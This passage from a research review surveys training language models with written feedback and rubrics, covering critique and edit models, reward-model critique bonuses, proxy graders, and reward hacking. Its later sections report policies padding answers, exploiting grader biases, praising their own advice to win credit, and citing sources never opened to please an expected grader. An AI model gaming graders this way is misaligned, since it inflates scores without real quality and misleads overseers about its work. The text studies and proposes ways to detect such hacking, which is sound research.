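Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested written feedback on summaries of Reddit posts. InstructGPT summarised 100 posts, and the researchers wrote feedback on each summary. The model then wrote 20 revisions of each summary with the feedback in its prompt. The researchers kept the revision closest in meaning to the feedback, as measured by a model that turns text into comparable lists of numbers, and trained GPT-3 on these revisions. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to ones written by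 Reddit users 51% of the time, compared with 44% for a model trained on the unrevised summaries. Both figures have a standard error of 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The same group extended the method to 5,000 summaries in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), with paid annotators writing the feedback. This time, choosing the revision closest to the feedback worked no better than choosing at random. The researchers think this is because their own earlier feedback often described the ideal summary, while the annotators' feedback was more varied. They instead used a model to judge whether each revision incorporated the feedback, which worked slightly better than chance.

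Much of the improvement came from asking for a revision. Evaluators preferred the revised summary to the original 59.4% of the time when the model had no feedback and 63.9% of the time when it did. Feedback had a larger effect on what the model fixed. Revisions addressed the annotator's most important point 49.6% of the time with feedback and 30.8% without it.

Scheurer and colleagues also had annotators compare pairs of summaries. Summaries from the policy trained on revisions beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. When a reward model trained on the comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries from that policy, the figure rose to 50.8%. The combination did better than either kind of feedback alone, which suggests that reasons and comparisons supply partly different information.

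*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to programming, where tests can show whether a revision works. In one example, a program meant to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list instead adds up the three smallest numbers, positive or not. The annotator's feedback explains this error and says the program needs to ignore negative numbers and zero, whereas a failed test shows only that something is wrong.

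The researchers trained one model to repair programs, using 44 examples of human feedback and human repairs. This repair model then received human feedback on 128 tasks that the original model had never solved, and repaired 78 of them. Training the original model on those 78 repairs raised the share of new problems it solved on the first try from 26% to 36%. Training it on the annotators' own repairs gave 33%, and training it on the dataset's reference solutions gave 22%. The reference solutions may have been harder to learn from because they looked less like code the model would write.

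Feedback and repairs written by InstructGPT gave only 19% to 25%. Its feedback sometimes described a faulty program as correct or addressed something irrelevant. Chen and colleagues expected this gap to narrow as models improved, and results from a 2022 model are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Repairs succeeded less often when the feedback covered several bugs at once. This may favour per-criterion feedback, which already separates the faults, but the study didn't test giving feedback on one bug at a time. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) later brought the summarisation and coding work together in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* and concluded that learning from written feedback was more effective than learning from example answers alone.

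The programming results depended on tests that removed every failed repair, and there are no such tests for a tax memo. If a model changes the date in a memo but also invents a source, someone has to notice the invented source before the policy learns to imitate the memo.

### Reasons that teach a model to critique

A justification applies to one output, so experts would have to keep writing new ones as the policy changes, unless a model is trained to write them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained such a model in *HelpSteer3* on feedback from more than 7,000 annotators, using the same vendors and entry requirements as *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Each annotator wrote 2 to 10 sentences on how helpful a response was overall, not on separate criteria. Other annotators then edited the responses to follow the feedback.

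The researchers trained two models from Llama 3.3 70B. The feedback model learned to write critiques from about 82,000 annotated responses, and the edit model learned to revise from about 14,000 edited ones. At first, the edit model returned around 30% of responses unchanged. Most of a human edit repeats the original text, so a model can get most words right by copying everything. The researchers fixed this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to score good edits higher than bad or missing ones.

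One model answers the user's question, the feedback model writes ten critiques, and the edit model revises the answer using up to three of them. On Arena Hard, where an AI judge scores answers to difficult user requests, this process raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a stronger model, rose from 85.0 to 87.0.

To test whether the critiques mattered, Wang and colleagues trained another edit model on the same edits without them. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for the matching version with critiques. But on AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the version without critiques scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. They conclude that critiques help mainly on difficult tasks. The margins of error on Arena Hard are about 1.5 points either way, so the evidence for this is weak.

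A larger version of the system revised eight answers per question, used 16 useful critiques for each, and picked the best result with a reward model, scoring 91.0. Generating 16 answers and picking the best took a similar amount of computation and scored 88.5. In a small human evaluation of the larger system, annotators preferred its answer on 16 prompts, preferred the original model's on 7, and rated them about the same on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

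The improved answers can also become training data, so the human critiques indirectly shape the policy's weights. Training Llama 3.3 70B on them raised its Arena Hard score from 62.4 to 88.8, but most of that gain may have come from imitating Nemotron, the stronger model that wrote the first drafts. Training Nemotron on improved versions of its own answers is a fairer test, and it raised Nemotron's score from 85.0 to 88.4.

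### Reasons that check a reward model's reasoning

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing between them. Developers usually train these models by rewarding them for choosing the answer that people preferred. With only two options, a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model compares two explanations of the French Revolution. It declares both factually correct and picks the first for its structure. The human annotator also picked the first, but did so because the second contained historical errors.

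The researchers, at Alibaba, estimate that 20% to 30% of correct choices come with flawed critiques. They report rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters; the last two are above that range. On mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because a wrong method seldom leads to the right number.

In these figures, "flawed" means that Gemini 2.5 Pro found too little overlap between the model's critique and the human's. A model whose critique included a real fault the annotator had missed would therefore count as flawed. To find the best way of judging critiques, the researchers labelled 49 by hand as correct or incorrect and compared several automatic methods with their labels.

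| Method of judging a critique | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether the critique is correct | 73.5% | 49.0% |
| Compare all its points with the human critique | 85.7% | 77.6% |
| Compare only the main points | 91.8% | 85.7% |

GPT-5 mini was right about half the time without the human critique and in 42 of 49 cases with it. With so few cases, its true accuracy with the critique could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 93%. The researchers chose GPT-5 mini with main points for training because it was cheaper.

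The two comparison rows use a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × matching points / (points in the model's critique + points in the human critique)

Suppose the accountant gives two main reasons for preferring memo B, and a reward model gives three. If two of them match, F1 is 4/5 = 0.8. If only one matches, it is 2/5 = 0.4. The researchers count a critique as sound if F1 is above 0.5, and they reward the model as follows:

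- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if it chooses the wrong answer
- 1 if it chooses the right answer with an unsound critique
- 1 + λ if it chooses the right answer with a sound critique

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The table shows how the bonus affects four attempts at the same comparison when λ is 0.5 and training uses GRPO.

| Choice | Critique | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
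|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 1 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Right | Unsound | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Wrong | Unsound | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |
| Wrong | Unsound | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.96 |

Training still encourages the lucky guess, but less than half as strongly as the choice with a sound critique. The bonus also helps when all four attempts choose correctly, because their rewards would otherwise be equal.

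A wrong choice never earns the bonus, because wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. When the researchers removed this rule, accuracy fell on most of their tests. The model could also exploit the bonus. When they rewarded it for covering more of the human's points without penalizing extra ones, it wrote far too many criticisms. With F1, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, so they told GPT-5 mini to check for repetition.

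Most preference datasets contain no written reasons. Only 36,255 of the 164,062 pairs in the main experiment had them, all from the HelpSteer3 annotators. Giving the bonus on those pairs alone made the reward model worse than giving no bonus, probably because different rules then applied to the two parts of the data. Wang and colleagues therefore trained an auxiliary model, MetaRM, on pairs with human reasons to predict the reward from the prompt, the two answers and the critique. They used it to supply the bonus for the remaining pairs.

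MetaRM has to be updated throughout training because the reward model's critiques change. At each step, the researchers updated MetaRM on new critiques of the pairs with human reasons, then used it on the other pairs. A version trained only once became less accurate over time. In an experiment where half the pairs had human reasons, using the updated version worked about as well as having human reasons for all of them.

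A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained with the full method scored higher on all seven tests than one trained on correct choices alone, by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. On HelpSteer3, for example, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 73.8%. The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy. Four AI judges preferred the policy trained with the full-method reward model in 52.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 39.4%. This suggests that better critiques lead to better training, but no person compared the two policies.

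### Reasons that become a proxy reward

The written reasons can also supply the criteria for a reward. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) used a language model, DeepSeek V3, to turn the HelpSteer3 feedback into yes/no judgements. If an annotator wrote that code needed more inline comments, the model recorded "no" for "includes inline comments". The model had to quote the words that supported each judgement, and the researchers discarded judgements whose quotations didn't match the feedback. They also dropped the 13.8% of judgements in which the response only partly met the criterion.

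The strictest filter kept a criterion only if all the other annotators had raised a similar one about the same response. This left about 100,000 of the original 1.2 million criteria. The filter removes eccentric complaints, but it would also remove a criterion about a serious error that only one specialist noticed.

People wrote the reasons in this study, but a model turned them into criterion scores. Three volunteers each checked 126 of the extracted judgements against the original feedback. A majority of them agreed with the model in 88.9% of cases, but they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa 0.447). Even so, reward models trained on the extracted judgements outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on the same amount of data, and also let developers choose which criterion to score.

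Annotators wrote the HelpSteer3 reasons before training began, and about responses from other models. A policy changes during training, so its outputs may soon have faults that no one has described. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) addresses this by collecting new critiques during training. Ye and Benton trained policies on two tasks that have no simple test of success. In both, a frontier model stood in for the human expert, writing a detailed critique of each output and scoring it from 0 to 100.

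| | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a 1,000-word short story | Plan the first experiment for an AI alignment research proposal |
| Policy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Stand-in expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Gain from training directly on the expert's scores | 39 points | 18 points |

The last row sets the upper limit. Reaching it took on the order of 100,000 expert scores, far too many to collect from people. Ye and Benton instead used a second copy of the policy's starting model as a proxy grader, and measured how much of the possible gain they could get with fewer expert samples:

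gap recovered = (final expert score − starting score) / (best expert score − starting score)

Giving the proxy only the expert's grading instructions recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans. In both cases the expert's score soon began to fall while the proxy's kept rising, which is over-optimisation. The researchers found this hard to reverse, so they tried to catch it early. Their first method puts what the expert has written into the proxy's prompt:

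1. The current policy writes new outputs, and the expert critiques and scores a sample of them.
2. The expert model uses ten of its critiques to write a rubric for the proxy. The researchers repeat this to get 10 or 20 rubrics.
3. They keep the three rubrics that best reproduce the expert's scores on 800 to 960 other outputs.
4. The policy trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores.
5. The expert scores 100 new outputs. If its scores have not fallen significantly, step 4 repeats. If they have, the process returns to step 1.

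Most of the expert samples therefore go to choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, not to writing the rubrics. Step 3 looks at how well the proxy and the expert agree about which outputs are better than others for the same prompt. A simplified calculation explains why this matters:

change in expert score ≈ step size × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

Suppose the proxy gives three stories advantages of 1, 0 and −1, and the expert scores them 60, 50 and 40. The average of advantage times score is (60 + 0 − 40) / 3 = 6.7, so training should raise the expert's score. If the policy then learns a florid style that the proxy rewards but the expert dislikes, the expert's scores might become 40, 50 and 60. The average is then −6.7, and further training should lower the expert's score. In practice, the formula often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling,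 perhaps because incoherent or overlong outputs can make quality collapse suddenly.

### Rubric prompts compared with fine-tuning

The second method fine-tunes the proxy on the expert's critiques and scores so that it learns to write similar assessments. Ye and Benton collected fresh critiques and updated the proxy at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 training steps, rather than waiting for over-optimisation.

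| How the proxy learned from the expert | Gap recovered on stories | Gap recovered on research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics in the prompt | Up to 35%, with 1/50 of the expert samples | About 35%, with 1/30 of the samples |
| Fine-tuning on smaller batches of critiques | About 80%, with as little as 1/20 of the samples | 100%, with 1/10 of the samples |
| Fine-tuning on larger batches | 100%, with 1/3 of the samples | 100% |

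Rubrics helped a lot with stories but not with research plans, where the original grading instructions did just as well. The difference between 35% and 39% is less than one point on the expert's scale. Haiku 4.5 is a stronger model than Qwen3-8B and may have needed less guidance. On both tasks, nearly all the benefit came from the first set of rubrics. New rubrics did little to improve the policy after it had over-optimised.

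Fine-tuning recovered much more of the gap but needed more critiques. Training on a small batch made Qwen3-8B agree less with the expert than before. The working version that needed the fewest critiques used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 at each update. Annotators in the 2023 programming study took an average of 27 minutes to write feedback on one program and repair it. At that rate, the first 3,000 critiques alone would take 1,350 hours, about as much expert time as the whole of ProfBench, so even a twentyfold saving could leave the method expensive with human experts.

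Collecting fresh critiques also made the proxy more reliable. The researchers trained new policies from scratch, each with a proxy from a different round of one story experiment. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the one from the first round, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, did not. Later critiques seem to have covered faults that appear only after some training.

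### Full critiques compared with scores alone

To find out what the written critiques added, Ye and Benton trained another proxy for the story task on the expert's scores alone. It started with 20,000 scored stories, the same number as the larger fine-tuning batches. Each update brought it back into agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. The proxy trained on full critiques lasted through intervals of 800 steps and recovered the whole gap.

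They also ran the reverse experiment, removing the scores. The proxy saw one of the expert's critiques and wrote its own assessment of the story. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the critique, then trained the proxy to write the remaining assessments without seeing the critiques. With 3,000 initial critiques, this recovered about 80% of the gap, and adding the scores gave no measurable improvement on this task.

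However, the proxies also differed in their output: the one trained on scores gave a number directly, while the others wrote an assessment first. Some of their advantage may have come from reasoning about the story before scoring it rather than from what the expert had written. A proxy that wrote its own assessments but learned only from the expert's scores would separate the two effects. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and they tested the proxy without critiques only on stories.

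The stand-in expert also differs from a human one. Opus 4.1's scores for the same story typically varied by 4 or 5 points out of 100, and a single model can't reproduce the kind of disagreement that divided the three psychiatrists. It also wrote its critique before its score, so it could draw on the critique when choosing the score. A human expert may form an impression first and find reasons afterwards.

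### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Psychologists have long doubted that people know why they prefer something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and people instead described differences in quality that didn't exist.

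Wu ran a related test with 50 crowd workers who were not chosen for expertise. They compared pairs of AI answers, picked the better one and then explained their choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Their explanations for the swapped answers were as long as their genuine ones and took as much time to write.

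One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Other explanations of swapped answers described the participant's original choice, and some were too vague to match to either answer.

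The study shows that a reason can be fluent and specific without having led to the choice. It doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons, because the page had misled them about what they had chosen. They also couldn't see the two answers side by side when explaining, so some of them may have forgotten the original. An accountant who has spent twenty minutes on a memo would be more likely to notice a swap, but no one appears to have tested this with experts.

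Language models can make the same mistake. Wu told 15 models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier explanation was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only their choice, four models became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1, for example, accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time with its explanation present and 51.7% of the time without it. Using a model's reasons instead of a person's does not guarantee that they are the real reasons for the choice.

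Wu recommends asking people to state their criteria before they decide. Per-criterion feedback already does this, which may make invented reasons less likely, though the study didn't test that. The format also makes many reasons easier to check. The memo's deadline is wrong whether or not it lowered the accountant's opinion. A reason can therefore be true of the output without having caused the score. How much this matters depends on how the developer uses the reason.

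When a reason is used to revise an answer, it mainly has to be true. Suppose the accountant disliked a memo because of its jargon but wrote only that the deadline was wrong. A revision would correct the deadline, which is worth doing, but keep the jargon. Similarly, if annotators tend to mention faults that are easy to describe, a model that learns to write critiques from their comments will look for those faults and miss others. Developers can detect the problem by asking experts whether the revisions are better, without showing them the critiques.

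The method from Wang and colleagues at Alibaba is more vulnerable to stated reasons that aren't the real ones, because it rewards a match with the reason a person gave. If an annotator preferred an answer for its confident tone but praised its accuracy, a reward model would earn the bonus for citing accuracy but not for citing tone. The improvement on all seven tests suggests that the human reasons contained useful information on average, but it can't show how many were the annotators' real reasons.

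A proxy built from reasons learns the standard that experts describe, which may differ from the one they apply. That can be an advantage. If accountants unknowingly favour long memos but never give length as a reason, the proxy is less likely to learn that bias. But, like a rubric, the proxy will miss any valuable quality that experts can't put into words, and the policy can lose that quality without any drop in reward.

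A written reason can also contradict the score beside it. No study seems to have directly measured how often this happens. It could happen when an expert misreads a scale, as psychiatrist C may have done in the study of three psychiatrists by reading the harm scale backwards. A written reason beside each score would have shown which way C was reading it. When a model uses the feedback to revise an answer, the contradiction might do little damage, because the model follows the text. A reward based on the score would push training in the wrong direction, and a proxy trained on both the score and the reason would learn from conflicting data.

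A developer can look for contradictions between scores and reasons by hiding the scores, asking a second expert to guess each one from the reason alone, and returning the large mismatches to the first expert. Finding out whether a reason caused a score takes an experiment, such as correcting the deadline in the accountant's memo, changing nothing else, and mixing the memo into a later batch. If the accountant still gives the memo a 0 for the deadline, the wrong date wasn't the reason for the original score.

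## What happens when a model is trained hard against stated criteria?

A model's rubric score can keep rising long after its answers have stopped improving. The criteria may leave out something the expert values, the grader may give undeserved credit, or the model may learn to predict what the grader rewards and produce that. A better grader makes fewer mistakes but can't make up for missing criteria. In one medical experiment, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. Most of this evidence comes from AI graders and judges, not from experts.

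### Three tax memos with full marks

Ye and Benton saw their stand-in expert's scores fall while the proxy's kept rising. This can happen with a rubric. Suppose the accounting firm trains its agent for thousands of steps on the rubric that gives points for the right deadline, the extension and the penalty, and deducts them for an invented source. The agent might then write three memos that get full marks but the accountant wouldn't accept.

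| Problem | The memo | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | It meets every criterion but runs to nine pages, and the owner can't find the deadline. | Have accountants judge whole memos without the rubric. |
| Fooled grader | It says that extensions are available but not how to get one, and the grader marks the extension as explained. | Have accountants recheck the grader's verdicts. |
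| Approval-seeking | It cites an IRS page that the agent never opened, because the agent expected the grader to check only for a citation. | Change what the agent believes about the grader and see whether its work changes. |

A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward without getting better at what the developer wanted. A memo may be entirely correct even if the agent never opened one of its sources. But the agent's work depends on what it expects the grader to check, so it may skip more steps when it expects a less strict grader.

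### What the criteria leave out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated missing criteria from grading mistakes. At the data company Scale AI, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. A language model wrote the criteria and an AI grader applied them. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without it. If their preferences change without the rubric, the rubric is probably missing something.

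In the medical run with the more accurate of two training graders, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Overall quality fell by 1.02 points.

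The criteria may explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% depended on whether it was correct or avoided a fault. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way an answer can be padded, misleading or subtly false. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria also put most of the weight, 76%, on what an answer contains.

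This explanation is based on correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the model with criteria against padding, and they ran each configuration only once. They also didn't have physicians compare the answers, and AI judges can miss what experts value even when they judge without a rubric.

To test this on scientific writing, Meta researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. AI judges preferred the replacement to the expert's original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged, according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on Meta's research blog. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each task, the replacement scored higher every time. These rubrics rewarded breadth and fluent prose,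 and penalised deliberate omissions. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish* (2025) describes a similar bias, in which language models prefer their own writing to that of Nobel Prize winners.

Meta's remedy, reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics, takes the expert's text as the standard. A model writes an alternative to each expert passage, and the team revises the instructions for generating rubrics until the expert passages score higher. The team then trains the policy on the new rubrics and repeats the process with the improved policy's writing. In an early test on held-out papers, the average score of the human-written passages went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 above it over seven rounds of revision. The experts supply only finished work, with no criteria, scores or reasons, so the method might capture qualities they can't describe. But it assumes the expert's version is better,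 so a careless introduction by a good scientist would push the rubric in the wrong direction.

Meta then trained Qwen3.5-27B this way. AI graders scored its writing using Meta's own rubrics, on a scale that puts human writing at 10. Its paper sections reached 9.60 and its stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0. Humans also made 38 blind judgements. In 18, the researchers judged sections written for their own papers, and preferred the trained model's to the untrained model's 16 times. In the other 20, readers preferred the trained model's stories 19 times. Nobody compared the trained model's writing with an expert's, so the judgements are evidence of improvement but not of expert quality. A Meta researcher's claim to have "solved the AI slop problem" ("slop" means low-quality AI text) goes well beyond this evidence.

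### Finding missing criteria during training

Some faults appear only after a policy has trained for a while, so nobody can list them in advance. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the example of a rubric that awards 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant fact about solubility still gets all 9 points, and so does an answer with a useful extra detail. Their method looks for such differences at every training step:

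1. The current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers to a prompt.
2. A language model compares the answers in pairs and turns any important difference that the rubric doesn't cover into a new weighted criterion.
3. It removes duplicates, which usually leaves about eight new criteria.
4. An AI grader scores the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together, and the policy trains on the result.

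Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that missing criteria can do. If the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of yes/no criteria, then:

error in the training update ≤ G × sum of the missing criteria's weights

G is the typical size of the update that one output causes per point of reward. Suppose the accountant would give 2 points for brevity and 3 for plain language, but the rubric includes neither. Adding a brevity criterion lowers the upper limit on the error from 5G to 3G, though the actual error may not shrink. The argument also assumes that the expert holds the new criterion.

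The researchers tested the method on two datasets. Experts wrote the questions and criteria for the first, which covers physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The second consists of everyday prompts, with criteria written by other human annotators. In the results below, the first two columns are for models trained on the expert dataset, and the last two are for models trained on the everyday prompts. AlpacaEval can favour long answers, so it also has a version that corrects for length.

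| What the reward was based on | Score on expert criteria | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.6 | 34.7 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| A grader's single score | 36.7 | 34.5 | 42.2 | 26.9 |
| Model-written criteria | 37.1 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human-written criteria | 39.2 | 36.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human-written, plus new criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 33.6 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
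| Human-written, plus new criteria from pairs | 41.5 | 38.1 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Criteria drawn from comparing pairs of answers gave the best result in every column. Training on new criteria drawn from one answer at a time lowered the science score below that of the untrained model. Comparing two answers probably makes it easier to find what separates a better one from a worse one.

The length correction shrinks the benefit, however. Human-written criteria alone raised the AlpacaEval score by 16.4 points, but this gain vanished after the correction, much as Mahmoud and colleagues' findings would suggest. The new criteria added 8.6 points before the correction and 2.4 after it. Some of the new criteria targeted padding, and one rewards an answer for avoiding "over-specification and over-enumeration".

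In this study, experts wrote only the original criteria, and a model found all the new ones. An accountant could also find new criteria by comparing an early memo with a recent one and naming any difference that matters but isn't in the rubric. She couldn't do this for every prompt at every step, but she could compare a few pairs at intervals, as Ye and Benton's stand-in expert did with its critiques. The comparison may also remind her of things she values but took for granted when she wrote the rubric.

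### Criteria from experts and from models

In the same experiment, training on human-written criteria led to better results than training on model-written criteria on seven of nine measures. However, some of those measures scored answers against human-written criteria, which favours a policy trained on similar ones. On GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed correct answers, the two kinds of criteria led to nearly equal results. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found little difference between physicians' criteria and those a model wrote from a reference answer.

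In *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026), a language model reads a description of an agent's task and writes a rubric of roughly five criteria, each with descriptions of five score levels. Five specialists rated rubrics from several sources on a scale from 1 to 5, for 60 tasks such as using websites and calling software tools.

| Source of the rubric | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
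| Generic criteria (helpfulness, safety, fluency) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Hand-written template for the field | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Experts | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| ADARUBRIC | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

The model came close to the experts, with the largest gap in completeness. It sometimes missed problems that people learn about by doing the work, such as websites that block automated visitors or limit requests. These gaps may matter more in training than in the ratings, because a policy trained to raise its score can neglect whatever the rubric omits.

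In Ding's study, agents trained with generated criteria completed at least 24.0% of the tasks on WebArena, a test of work on websites, compared with 22.4% for the hand-written template and 19.1% for generic criteria. Fitting the criteria to the task therefore seems to help. Ding didn't train agents on the expert rubrics, so the study doesn't show what an agent would gain from an expert's better coverage.

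### When the grader gives undeserved credit

Even a complete rubric can fail if the grader applies it badly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as a sum of three parts:

grader's score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging repeated verdicts reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a grader adds 0.2 to any memo that sounds confident. If a hesitant memo and a confident one both deserve 0.6, the confident one gets 0.8, and training makes confident memos more common. The policy can raise its average score without writing better memos. Rezaei and colleagues mention a cruder exploit from earlier work, in which a policy learned to praise its own advice as the most relevant and the grader often accepted this claim.

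To measure such errors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with two graders of different quality. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel of stronger models on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

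If the tax agent gains credit for the deadline (5 points) and the extension (3 points), and the whole panel rejects the credit for the extension, the measured rate of undeserved credit is 3/8, or 37.5%. The true rate may be higher, because credits that only one or two judges reject don't count as undeserved.

| Training grader | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
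| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, most of the new credit was undeserved by the end of training. Policies two and four times as large showed the same pattern on the medical prompts. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with gpt-oss-120b improved to the end. The panel is imperfect, since its members matched human experts' verdicts only about as well as the experts match one another.

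Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29%, the grader accepted something only loosely related. A tax memo could earn undeserved credit by naming Form 7004 without saying when to file it, by hinting that lateness is expensive instead of estimating the penalty, or by explaining the extension for a different type of corporation. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might prevent many of these mistakes, although the researchers didn't test this.

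### Ways to limit the damage

A developer can stop training before the answers get worse, but the training grader's score won't show when. In the runs with GPT-4o-mini, it kept rising to the end. Mahmoud and colleagues found a substitute that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then measure how likely the policy would be to write those same answers without seeing the rubric:

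gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

A gap of −0.3 means that each word or word fragment is, on average, about 26% less likely without the rubric. As the policy learns the rubric, the gap moves towards zero. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training. But it can't reveal missing criteria. In the runs with the better grader, the gap kept improving to the end, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

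Another remedy is to vary the criteria during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random set of criteria from each rubric at every training step and scores all the answers to a prompt on the criteria that remain. Removing 30% to 50% works best. A second version removes similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate of a removed criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. Dropping criteria makes it harder for a policy to exploit one badly graded criterion, but it should help less when the grader makes the same mistake on every criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs flawed rubrics before training starts, and developers could combine the two methods.

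A grader can also learn to reject bad criteria. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, began by measuring how much harm such criteria do. Their reward models had to choose the better of two answers when the worse one had the more appealing style. A model based on Qwen3-8B chose correctly 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a good rubric and 49.3% with a poor one, about the same as guessing. GPT-5 had sorted the rubrics partly by how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one, so the sorting itself accounts for some of this difference.

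To create training examples, Kawabata and Sugawara had a model write 16 rubrics for each of 5,000 preference pairs and measured how each rubric changed the model's own choice:

margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Suppose the margin is 0.4 without a rubric, so the model already leans towards the right answer. A rubric that raises the margin to 1.5 is helpful, and one that lowers it to −0.8 is misleading because it reverses the choice. A rubric that lowers it to 0.1 is neither. The researchers trained one model to write helpful rubrics and the reward model to label each rubric before using it. If the reward model labels a rubric misleading, it judges the answers without a rubric.

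When nine in ten rubrics were poor, this reward model was still right 70% of the time, compared with 52% for one that couldn't reject rubrics. A policy trained with it also scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, at 40.9% instead of 38.2% after correcting for length. No experts took part, and the preference labels came from the AI ratings in UltraFeedback. The method could backfire with expert criteria, because a reward model without an accountant's knowledge might reject a sound criterion that it can't interpret correctly.

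### When the model seeks approval

A policy whose goal is to satisfy the user behaves identically to one whose goal is to satisfy the grader as long as both goals require the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to distinguish them, defining reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

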